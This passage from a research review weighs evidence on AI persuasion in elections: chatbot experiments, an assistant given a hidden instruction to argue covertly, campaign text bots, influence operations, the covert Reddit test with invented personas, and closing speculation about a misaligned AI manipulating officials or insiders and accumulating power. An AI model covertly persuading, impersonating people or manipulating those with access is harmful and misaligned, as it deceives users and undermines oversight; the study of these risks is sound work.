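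This is the best evidence that the models' advantage comes from quantity. When limited in both length and speed, they were no more persuasive than a coached debater. We can't tell which limit mattered more, but together they reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim lost, compared with 0.3 per claim in the 2025 study. The two studies used different models and issues, but the lower figure is consistent with each extra claim adding less than the one before. A campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down in this way.

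Typed conversation suits a model better than it suits a canvasser, who normally talks to people face to face. The researchers also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, to keep out AI-generated text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign's staff could do both, which would reduce the models' lead in speed. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of them.

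### Donations of up to one pound

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm Appco tried to persuade people to give to Save the Children. Appco had raised money for the charity on British streets and doorsteps for years. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

The model increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a control group that had chatted about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues now describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from nearly three times in an earlier version of the paper. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

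The ratio also compares increases in donations, not total donations. People in the control group could donate too, so the totals raised by the model and the canvassers probably differed by much less than a factor of three.

Linch argues that the researchers overstate their result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict real donations. The participants were also giving away money they had only just received. By contrast, Appco raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £37 each. The experiment shows that a model can affect what people do as well as what they say, but the sums are too small to show how well it could persuade people to set up a monthly direct debit.

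### How long the effects last

In several experiments, roughly a third to two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained after about a month. In the 2025 study of UK issues, GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of its effect. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained, and Chen and colleagues found a similar share five weeks after chatbot conversations about tuition fees. The effect lasted longer in the conspiracy experiment, perhaps because a convincing rebuttal is harder to forget than a case for a policy, or because fewer people argue the other side afterwards.

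The effects mostly fade over longer periods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus.

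A 1.9-point effect from one conversation ten months earlier is still notable. It also reduces the likelihood that participants had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. But a campaign that relied on single conversations would have to hold most of them in the last few weeks before the vote. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Why a 2025 review found no advantage

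*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. In the 2026 experiments, models beat random survey participants by 8.2 points. If opinions had a standard deviation of about 25 points, that gap would be roughly a third of a standard deviation, far above the review's interval.

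Differences in the human persuaders can't explain this, since the 2026 experiments included much stronger ones. The review covered older models and mostly tested a different format. Seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections and little chance to use its speed. Of all 12, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 experiments also used the instructions that had worked best in earlier research.

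Results varied a lot between the studies in the review. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the format and the subject together, models did clearly better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 comparisons are too few for such an analysis, and format made no significant difference when they analysed it alone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger UK study did find an advantage of about 3 points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

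*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that an earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments also found AI and people about equal at changing attitudes. The meta-analysis was published in 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. AI can be persuasive even if it is no more persuasive than people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which contributed to the 2025 review, model-written messages changed views even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

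### Comparison with adverts and deepfakes

The tools are best compared by how much each added to what campaigners could already do. Tailoring added nothing to a good general message in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment and helped mainly on one issue in Tappin's. A deepfake did no more damage than a written report of the same scandal. A chatbot conversation, however, was about 3 points more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and chatbots beat expert human persuaders by about 5 points.

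The likely reason is that the earlier tools did little to improve the argument. Targeting changed who received a message, bots made it look popular, and deepfakes changed who seemed to be speaking. A chatbot gives people much more information and fits it to what they have just said. In the 2026 experiments, a model wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation, many times more than a television advert can hold.

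The chatbots also had an advantage in the subjects they were tested on. Many of their largest effects were on opinions about policies that people seldom think about, while most campaign research concerns candidates. In the US presidential race, where the chatbot and advert studies covered the most similar subjects, the chatbots' lead over adverts was much smaller.

Paying participants for their attention can't explain the whole difference, because Coppock and co-authors also paid people to watch their adverts. But outside an experiment, a 30-second advert can interrupt a programme whether or not the viewer is interested in politics, while a chatbot conversation requires someone willing to discuss politics for about ten minutes.

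## Language models in ordinary use and in campaigns

Outside paid surveys, few people spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. When researchers had an everyday assistant slip arguments into people's chats for eight weeks, opinions moved about a tenth as much as after one openly persuasive conversation. In the campaigns that have released figures, roughly one in a hundred voters replied to texts from a chatbot. Most of the covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed reached small audiences, but in October 2026 it described two that had placed material in real news outlets.

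### A persuasive assistant in daily use

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it much as they would ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks everyone used an ordinary version, and people who already had an AI assistant could import their preferences from it. The researchers wanted participants to know and trust the new assistant before it tried to persuade them.

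In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, kept the ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, the group of 632 also had one overt conversation about basic income during a survey, as in a standard experiment of this kind.

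The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians have paid it little attention, and it fits into conversations about money and work. The table gives the effects in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers report them.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
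|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical ballot on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect on the index is statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, which counts only movement in the intended direction, but borderline on the more usual two-sided test. The weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

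The stealth effect was about 0.09 times the overt effect. This is the lab-to-field ratio, the effect in ordinary use as a share of the effect in a survey experiment. Most such ratios compare studies with different participants and questions. Here both effects come from the same pool of voters, who answered the same questions about the same policy, so those differences can't explain the gap.

### Why the stealth arguments did so little

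Many participants never received the arguments. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, but the assistant had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

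Dividing by the share of people exposed, as with the New Haven canvassing visits, gives:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

The researchers' own, slightly stricter version counts only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and subtracts the share of people in the other groups who also had such a conversation. By this measure, the hidden instruction raised exposure by 51 percentage points, and its effect on the people it reached was 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136). The top of that interval is less than half the effect of the overt conversation.

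Both calculations assume that the instruction changed opinions only through the conversations they count. If the assistant also described poverty or taxes differently without naming basic income, some of the 0.034 came from people counted as unexposed, and the division overstates the effect on the rest. The researchers' version also assumes that the instruction never kept anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which seems safe.

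The overt effect was about 10.6 times the stealth effect. Low exposure accounts for a factor of about two, so among people who received the arguments, the overt effect was still about five times as large.

In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, single overt conversations about basic income with the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Weak models are therefore not the explanation. During the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A similar hidden instruction had the assistant present social media favourably to a random half of them, while the others got a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), and three weeks later 0.101 remained. So hidden persuasion worked reasonably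 well once people were discussing the subject.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a conversation. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. But people who were exposed had between three and four stealth conversations on average, or roughly 200 words in total. The typical person probably had fewer conversations, since heavy users raise the average. The number of words may matter less than whether someone is thinking about the subject, raising objections and getting answers.

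Timing probably matters too. Participants rated basic income immediately after the overt conversation, but days or weeks after most of the stealth ones. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.087 for openings in the previous seven days. The researchers warn that these groups may differ in other ways, such as interest in economics, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect fades within days.

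A fairer comparison would measure both effects after a similar delay. In several survey experiments about a third of the effect remained after a month, and in the social media test 60% remained after three weeks. Fading at those rates would reduce the overt effect from 0.36 to between 0.12 and 0.22, which is about two to three times the stealth effect on people who were exposed. The true figure is unknown because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the first stealth result turned out so small. The one-to-ten ratio is a sound estimate of how the two methods compared on the day of the survey, but it may exaggerate the difference that would last until an election.

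More exposure did not clearly increase persuasion. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. However, the interval for the difference in opinion change runs from −0.045 to 0.038 standard deviations, so more exposure could still have added an effect as large as the whole average effect.

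### How far the result generalises

The experiment covered only one policy, basic income, and the researchers expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election. The assistant also had unusually many chances to bring up basic income, because 4.5% of conversations on the platform were about everyday money and work and 1.8% were about economic problems. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so an assistant that waited for a natural chance to discuss abortion would hardly ever get one.

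Participants were also paid $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which probably gave the assistant more chances to influence them than unpaid use would have. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. They were also told in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them warier.

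Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than a determined company would achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade, although post-training made a large difference in the 2025 survey experiments on British issues. Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant, and much of the exposure came in the last three weeks.

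A company that pushed harder would be more likely to annoy its users. Even with one brief mention per conversation, people in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying people to chat, so the experiment can't show whether unpaid users would have left.

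### Text messages from campaign chatbots

Campaigns cannot rewrite ChatGPT's instructions, so some have tried to start their own conversations with voters. In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number used language models to exchange text messages with them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to reach more people than his staff could. These systems work from material the campaign has approved, and they both try to persuade voters and record what voters care about. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

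Few people respond to campaign chatbots. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Chen and colleagues turned viewers of their Meta advert into chatbot users at almost exactly the same rate. Taylor won by too wide a margin for the result to show whether the chatbot had any effect.

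Companies that sell the service report higher rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR 5% to 10% of people respond. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both statements can be true if each person received several texts, or if many responses were only requests to stop.

When few people reply to a campaign's texts, even a large effect on those who do adds little support overall. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000 voters, 17 reply, and every reply leads to a conversation as persuasive as the overt one about basic income, with a shift of 21 percentage points. The campaign then gains between three and four supporters, or about 0.36 points among everyone it contacted. If only the 10% to 20% of repliers who stay for a long conversation are affected, the gain is less than a tenth of a point.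 Both rough estimates are probably too high for a contest between parties, where voters are harder to move and those who reply may already support the candidate.

Northeastern University (2026) reports a study of the 2018 midterms in which ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. To gain as many votes through persuasion, a chatbot with a 1.7% reply rate would have to win over about one in seven of the people who answered. That is possible, but a campaign could find the chatbot worthwhile even if it gained only a few votes per 10,000 people, because software can run thousands of conversations at little extra cost.

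The available figures count replies and don't show how many of those people changed their minds. The vendors also told NPR that many clients prefer not to discuss their use of the technology, so the published cases may not be typical. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This disclosure could reduce replies, though in several survey experiments people who knew they were talking to AI still changed their minds.

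Tadepalli argues that election results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republican groups paid for most of the AI-made adverts, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a weak test, because a polling error that large would hide a half-point gain from AI. Voters also can't question an advert as they can a chatbot, so the adverts' failure would be little evidence about whether conversations with chatbots persuade people.

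### How far covert operations spread

Governments and hired firms also use language models in influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion or politics. AI companies can see some of this activity in their users' accounts and publish reports about it. OpenAI describes how far an operation spread using the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed for investigators who can observe posts but not the audience's opinions (*The Breakout Scale*).

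| Category | How far the material spread | Example rated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese-linked posts about US data centres, June 2026 |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The operation behind "Newstop Africa", as first rated in 2024 |
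| 4 | Mainstream media repeated it | Iranian articles under false names, October 2026 |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeated it | A Russian-run research centre in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | It prompted a policy response or other concrete action, or it included a call for violence | None reported |

Most operations have received low ratings. In its first report on the subject, in May 2024, OpenAI placed none of five operations above Category 2. The operation that ran Newstop Africa was rated Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with other organisations, but OpenAI (2025) found only 172 followers on its main X account. Its YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, with no sign that anyone had shared them or the media had cited them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described Chinese-linked accounts that tried to stir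 up opposition to American data centres. It found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own posts, and PC Gamer quotes its rating of Category 1.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they were the first the company had rated as high-impact. Tadepalli's case that AI-assisted operations fail relies on the 2024 ratings, so it needs at least this qualification.

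The Russian operators apparently controlled an organization called the Social Research Center through an invented director, "Mia Clark". It employed people in Latin America who seem not to have known who they were working for. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz led the government to deny the claim.

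The Iranian operators used seven false names to place almost 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. At least one placement was easy, since Daily Kos does not review community posts before they appear. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

Language models played a smaller part in the Russian operation, which was the more successful one. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, although they also made some fakes with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre's human staff seem to have produced much of its published research. The Iranian case is better evidence that AI helps, because ChatGPT polished the English of the articles and drafted the emails to editors. But the result still depended on editors and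 on outlets that already had readers. OpenAI concluded from 30 operations that those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Jamieson made a similar argument about the hacked emails of 2016.

### What threat reports can miss

Brookings published the Breakout Scale as a way to assess an operation without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour, so a high rating does not mean that many people changed their minds. A fake story still spreads when a politician repeats it to condemn it or a government denies it, though the denial may leave fewer people believing it. Operators' own reports can't establish whether an operation changed minds, because operators want to impress their superiors. OpenAI found, for example, that the Russian group had taken credit for events it had nothing to do with.

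A low rating can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for operations that do not seek wide exposure. An attempt to win over a few officials in private could succeed while staying in Category 1. OpenAI rated one operation's public posts at the low end of Category 2, but said it had too little evidence to judge the impact of the operation's attempts to manipulate individuals. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run about 100 fake political accounts. No post went viral, but the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

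Companies also see only the operations they detect on their own services. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company, and careful operators are less likely to get caught. The published operations may therefore be less skillful than average. Companies have reasons to report that they caught an operation, which makes them look vigilant, and that it achieved little, which makes them look responsible. Outside researchers can check the public posts but not the prompts.

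### The covert test on Reddit

Some evidence suggests that language models can persuade people outside paid surveys. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used them to post more than a thousand comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users mark the replies that change their minds. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned these marks several times as often as comments by people.

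The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written under false identities, including that of a survivor of sexual assault, and some used guesses about a user's age, sex or politics based on that person's earlier posts. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, many people protested, and the researchers decided not to publish.

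The results are also hard to interpret. Users may have given a reply a mark out of courtesy or to concede a small point, and nobody asked them about their opinions before or afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies, so the two kinds of comment may have gone to different discussions. Invented personal experiences can also persuade in ways that honest arguments can't, so it is difficult to attribute the results to the language model's reasoning.

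The advantage, even if it is real, does not contradict the basic income result. People who post in Change My View have already chosen a subject and asked to hear the other side, which the stealth assistant mostly failed to get people to do. The test suggests that AI can persuade a willing, unpaid audience, but most voters are not in that audience.

### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

A voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates chooses the subject. According to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Only some of those searches concern politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. The estimate comes from an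 AI-marketing company working for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, and both could gain if campaigns took chatbots more seriously.

Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only about 25 conversations. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

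Even 0.51% would be more than 650,000 conversations about elections a week if each of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots had one conversation a week. Many people have far more than one, and interest probably rose as voting approached, so the marketing company's estimate may be too low. However, Claude's users may not resemble other chatbots' users.

These conversations resemble the ones in survey experiments more closely than conversations a campaign can arrange by text message do. The user is paying attention and may trust the answer more because no party sent it. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. That is probably true of people who want to argue about the news, but someone who asks which candidate to choose, or what a ballot measure would do, is more likely to be undecided.

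The survey results come from models told to persuade, but the companies do not normally instruct their chatbots to favour a side, so the results cannot be applied directly to these answers. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that in tests six chatbots all declined to endorse false claims about election fraud, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. McQue found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and sometimes recommended candidates. These findings do not show how many votes such answers change. To measure that, researchers would need to follow people who ask chatbots for advice and compare them with similar people who don't.

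A company could also change its chatbot's answers on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. A chatbot that slanted only its replies to political questions would be harder to notice. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could still detect the change by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers.

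## Does the earlier record apply to advanced models?

Researchers can't test models that don't exist yet, so forecasts for more advanced models depend on which features of the earlier cases will stay the same. People who expect small effects point to voters' limited attention and settled loyalties, which better AI does not change. People who expect larger effects point to what models can do that adverts and bots could not, and to who controls the models. The case for small effects is fairly strong for election campaigns, but much weaker for the owner of a popular chatbot or someone trying to manipulate a few officials.

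### Limits that better AI does not remove

People's attention is limited, however much content AI produces. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay note that campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts alone in the 2024 US presidential election, so any new message competes with many others. They also cite a meta-analysis of commercial advertising from 1940 to 2004, in which spending 1% more typically raised sales by only about 0.1%.

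In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes false stories cheaper to produce but not to distribute. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and such stories were plentiful before AI. Extra stories therefore compete for the same readers, most of whom already agree with them.

The cost of chatbot persuasion supports the point about distribution. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. A model can write its side of a conversation for almost nothing, so most of the money is presumably spent getting people to talk to it. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

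Daepp and colleagues disagree that cost and distribution are the main limits, and put more weight on creators' fear of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This factual disagreement affects the forecast because everyone has to pay to reach voters, but a foreign government or an anonymous operator has little reason to fear a local court.

Settled loyalties also limit persuasion. In reply to the objection that repetition wears people down, Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeatedly hearing Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. But Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to polarised, close races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information. This is often the case in primaries, local elections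 and votes on unfamiliar ballot measures, and canvassers and chatbots have persuaded more people in such contests.

If rival parties both use the same tools, their gains should partly cancel, but in the 2026 midterms Republicans ran most of the AI-made adverts. Parties can copy a rival's chatbot within an election cycle or two, but they can't copy a rival's control of a platform.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to a history of false alarms. The fears about GPT-2 returned in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a bill in the US Congress to criminalize editing someone's photograph without consent. These cases are a good reason to distrust predictions based only on cheaper or more realistic content. They are weaker evidence about models that can argue, which GPT-2 could not. Tadepalli's evidence is more relevant because the models available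 to campaigns in 2026 had already beaten expert persuaders in experiments. Tadepalli calls those experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants had volunteered their attention.

### When voters start the conversation

An advert has to interrupt people, but millions now go to chatbots with their own questions about elections, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Getting people's attention is mostly not a problem in these conversations. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* points out that a chatbot can also respond to whatever the person says matters most, which no advert or deepfake could do. Developers can make chatbots more persuasive with extra training, as the experiments on British issues showed.

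Simon and Altay reply that people don't trust chatbots enough for this to matter much. They cite a 2024 survey of eight countries in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7% used it for that. But they expect trust to grow as models become more accurate. They also expect people to dismiss chatbots that contradict them, as many conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia.

They also suggest that models may persuade best when the evidence supports their case. GPT-4 reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. This is less reassuring for politics, because most political arguments are not about plain facts. There are true facts to cite for and against a tax rise or a candidate, and a model can leave out those that favour the other side, as Simon and Altay acknowledge.

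People's willingness to consult chatbots helps the companies that run them, and anyone who can pressure those companies. It does little to help an ordinary campaign, which can't decide what ChatGPT tells a voter.

### Owning the channel

Platforms could delete bot operators' accounts, but a platform's owner already has the audience and sets the rules. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so we can learn little about that case from the failure of AI persuasion in the midterms. Broadcasting is a closer comparison, and Russia's NTV had a large effect on an election where many voters had few other sources of news.

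Experiments on social media owners' power have been less alarming. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the companies' software. After three months, this had no measurable effect on various political attitudes. But the companies had designed their ranking to keep people interested, so turning it off does not show what a ranking designed to change votes could do.

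The eight-week experiment with a persuasive assistant tested deliberate influence, and the effect was small. That is the best reason to doubt that an assistant's owner could change many votes by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. It is weak evidence about an owner who slants the answers to direct questions about candidates, or who tries to influence users for years. Competition offers some protection because users who notice a slant can switch to another assistant, unless they live in a country where the government controls every available one.

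This disagreement is about facts, and a large enough experiment could settle most of it. However, only the companies could run one at full scale, and few would want to publish the result.

### Swarms that imitate public agreement

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could also make false accounts far more effective than the Russian ones of 2016. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

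They expect it to work by faking agreement. The accounts join different communities, learn how members talk, and express the same opinion in each. They like one another's posts so that the opinion looks popular. Members see seemingly unconnected people, perhaps from opposing parties, reach the same conclusion, and some adjust their own views and repeat the claim. This would be sensible if the agreement were real, because 50 people who reach a conclusion independently provide more evidence than one person does, but 50 accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than the operator alone.

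Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the Russian operation was limited partly by the cost and slowness of human labour. But its posts also went mostly to committed partisans, whose votes were unlikely to change. Cheaper posts would not solve that problem, because the same people would receive more of them. To change votes, a swarm of AI agents would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts did not reach. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect agents to do this by mapping social networks and tailoring their approach to each group, but nobody has measured whether they can.

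There is better evidence that AI can increase output. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. They also say there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but offers no measurement.

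Simon and Altay answer fears of AI "flooding" by arguing that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and that repeating a claim does not make it more believable if the source isn't trusted. This is a good answer to thousands of unknown accounts posting slogans, but a weaker one to an account that has spent a year giving useful advice in a parents' group before it mentions politics, because the group's members may have come to trust it.

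Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage often spreads further than careful argument and honest groups won't impersonate people. But two dishonest swarms could cancel each other's effect on votes and leave people less sure who is real. That outcome is harmless only if we count votes and ignore the loss of trust.

Some influence might not need a large audience. About 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, according to figures cited by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues. The people online include many journalists, officials and politicians, who could mistake a swarm's posts for national opinion and act on them. Operators can also publish text for AI companies to collect as training data. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles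 across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently for this purpose. If chatbots then repeated the articles' claims, those claims would reach people who had never visited the websites.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call these pathways conditional claims. Each step is plausible, but an effect on votes requires all of them to work, and most of the evidence so far concerns only the first few.

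### A few people with power or access

Election studies measure average effects on large groups. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much broader definition of persuasion that includes deceiving people, building relationships with them and changing what they pay attention to (Linch). Under that definition, an AI could do serious harm by persuading a few people, such as a minister, a general or an engineer with access to a secure system.

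Suppose a manipulative approach works on one person in 1,000. A campaign that used it on every voter would change 0.1% of votes, and a large field experiment would probably find no significant effect. If someone used it on 1,000 employees who could each unlock the same system, it would have about a 63% chance of working on at least one of them, provided the attempts were independent. Even an accurate election study showing that a method is nearly useless for winning votes could therefore provide almost no evidence about the danger to the company.

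The Arup fraud, in which criminals had to deceive only one employee, is closer to this kind of case than any election. Attackers can choose their target, study that person for weeks and lie freely. Researchers can't ethically do most of this to volunteers. Linch argues that the models' invented personal histories made the secret Reddit test both more realistic and unethical. Their accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors only rated written arguments, GPT-4o did better than about 78% of people. The tests used different measures, so deception may not explain the gap.

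Linch still puts the overall persuasive ability of current AI between an average person's and an average professional's, giving more weight to its limited visible impact than to the experiments. That weighting is reasonable for public persuasion but less so for private manipulation, which victims may never discover and organisations often don't disclose.

An AI might also gain influence without lying. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) compares such an AI to Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal authority. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. Senators got better seats and came to depend on him, although many disliked and distrusted him. Binder thinks an advanced AI could find such deals among far more people. Each person would benefit from their own deal and gain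 little by refusing it, even if nobody wanted the AI to become so powerful.

Binder recognises that competing AIs might limit this by offering better terms, but worries that a small lead could grow. A single historical example can't show how likely this is. An AI would also need to know what powerful people want and be able to deliver it, and the people who run it could restrict both.

A reply to the LessWrong forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that AIs may be like human technical advisers, who have their own biases and considerable influence, but whom politicians don't fully trust. Its writer expects, with low confidence, that only AIs that are superhuman at persuasion or decision-making would have larger effects. The comparison seems to fit an official who has several advisers, but it fits less well if the official asks the same AI to check what the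 other advisers have said.

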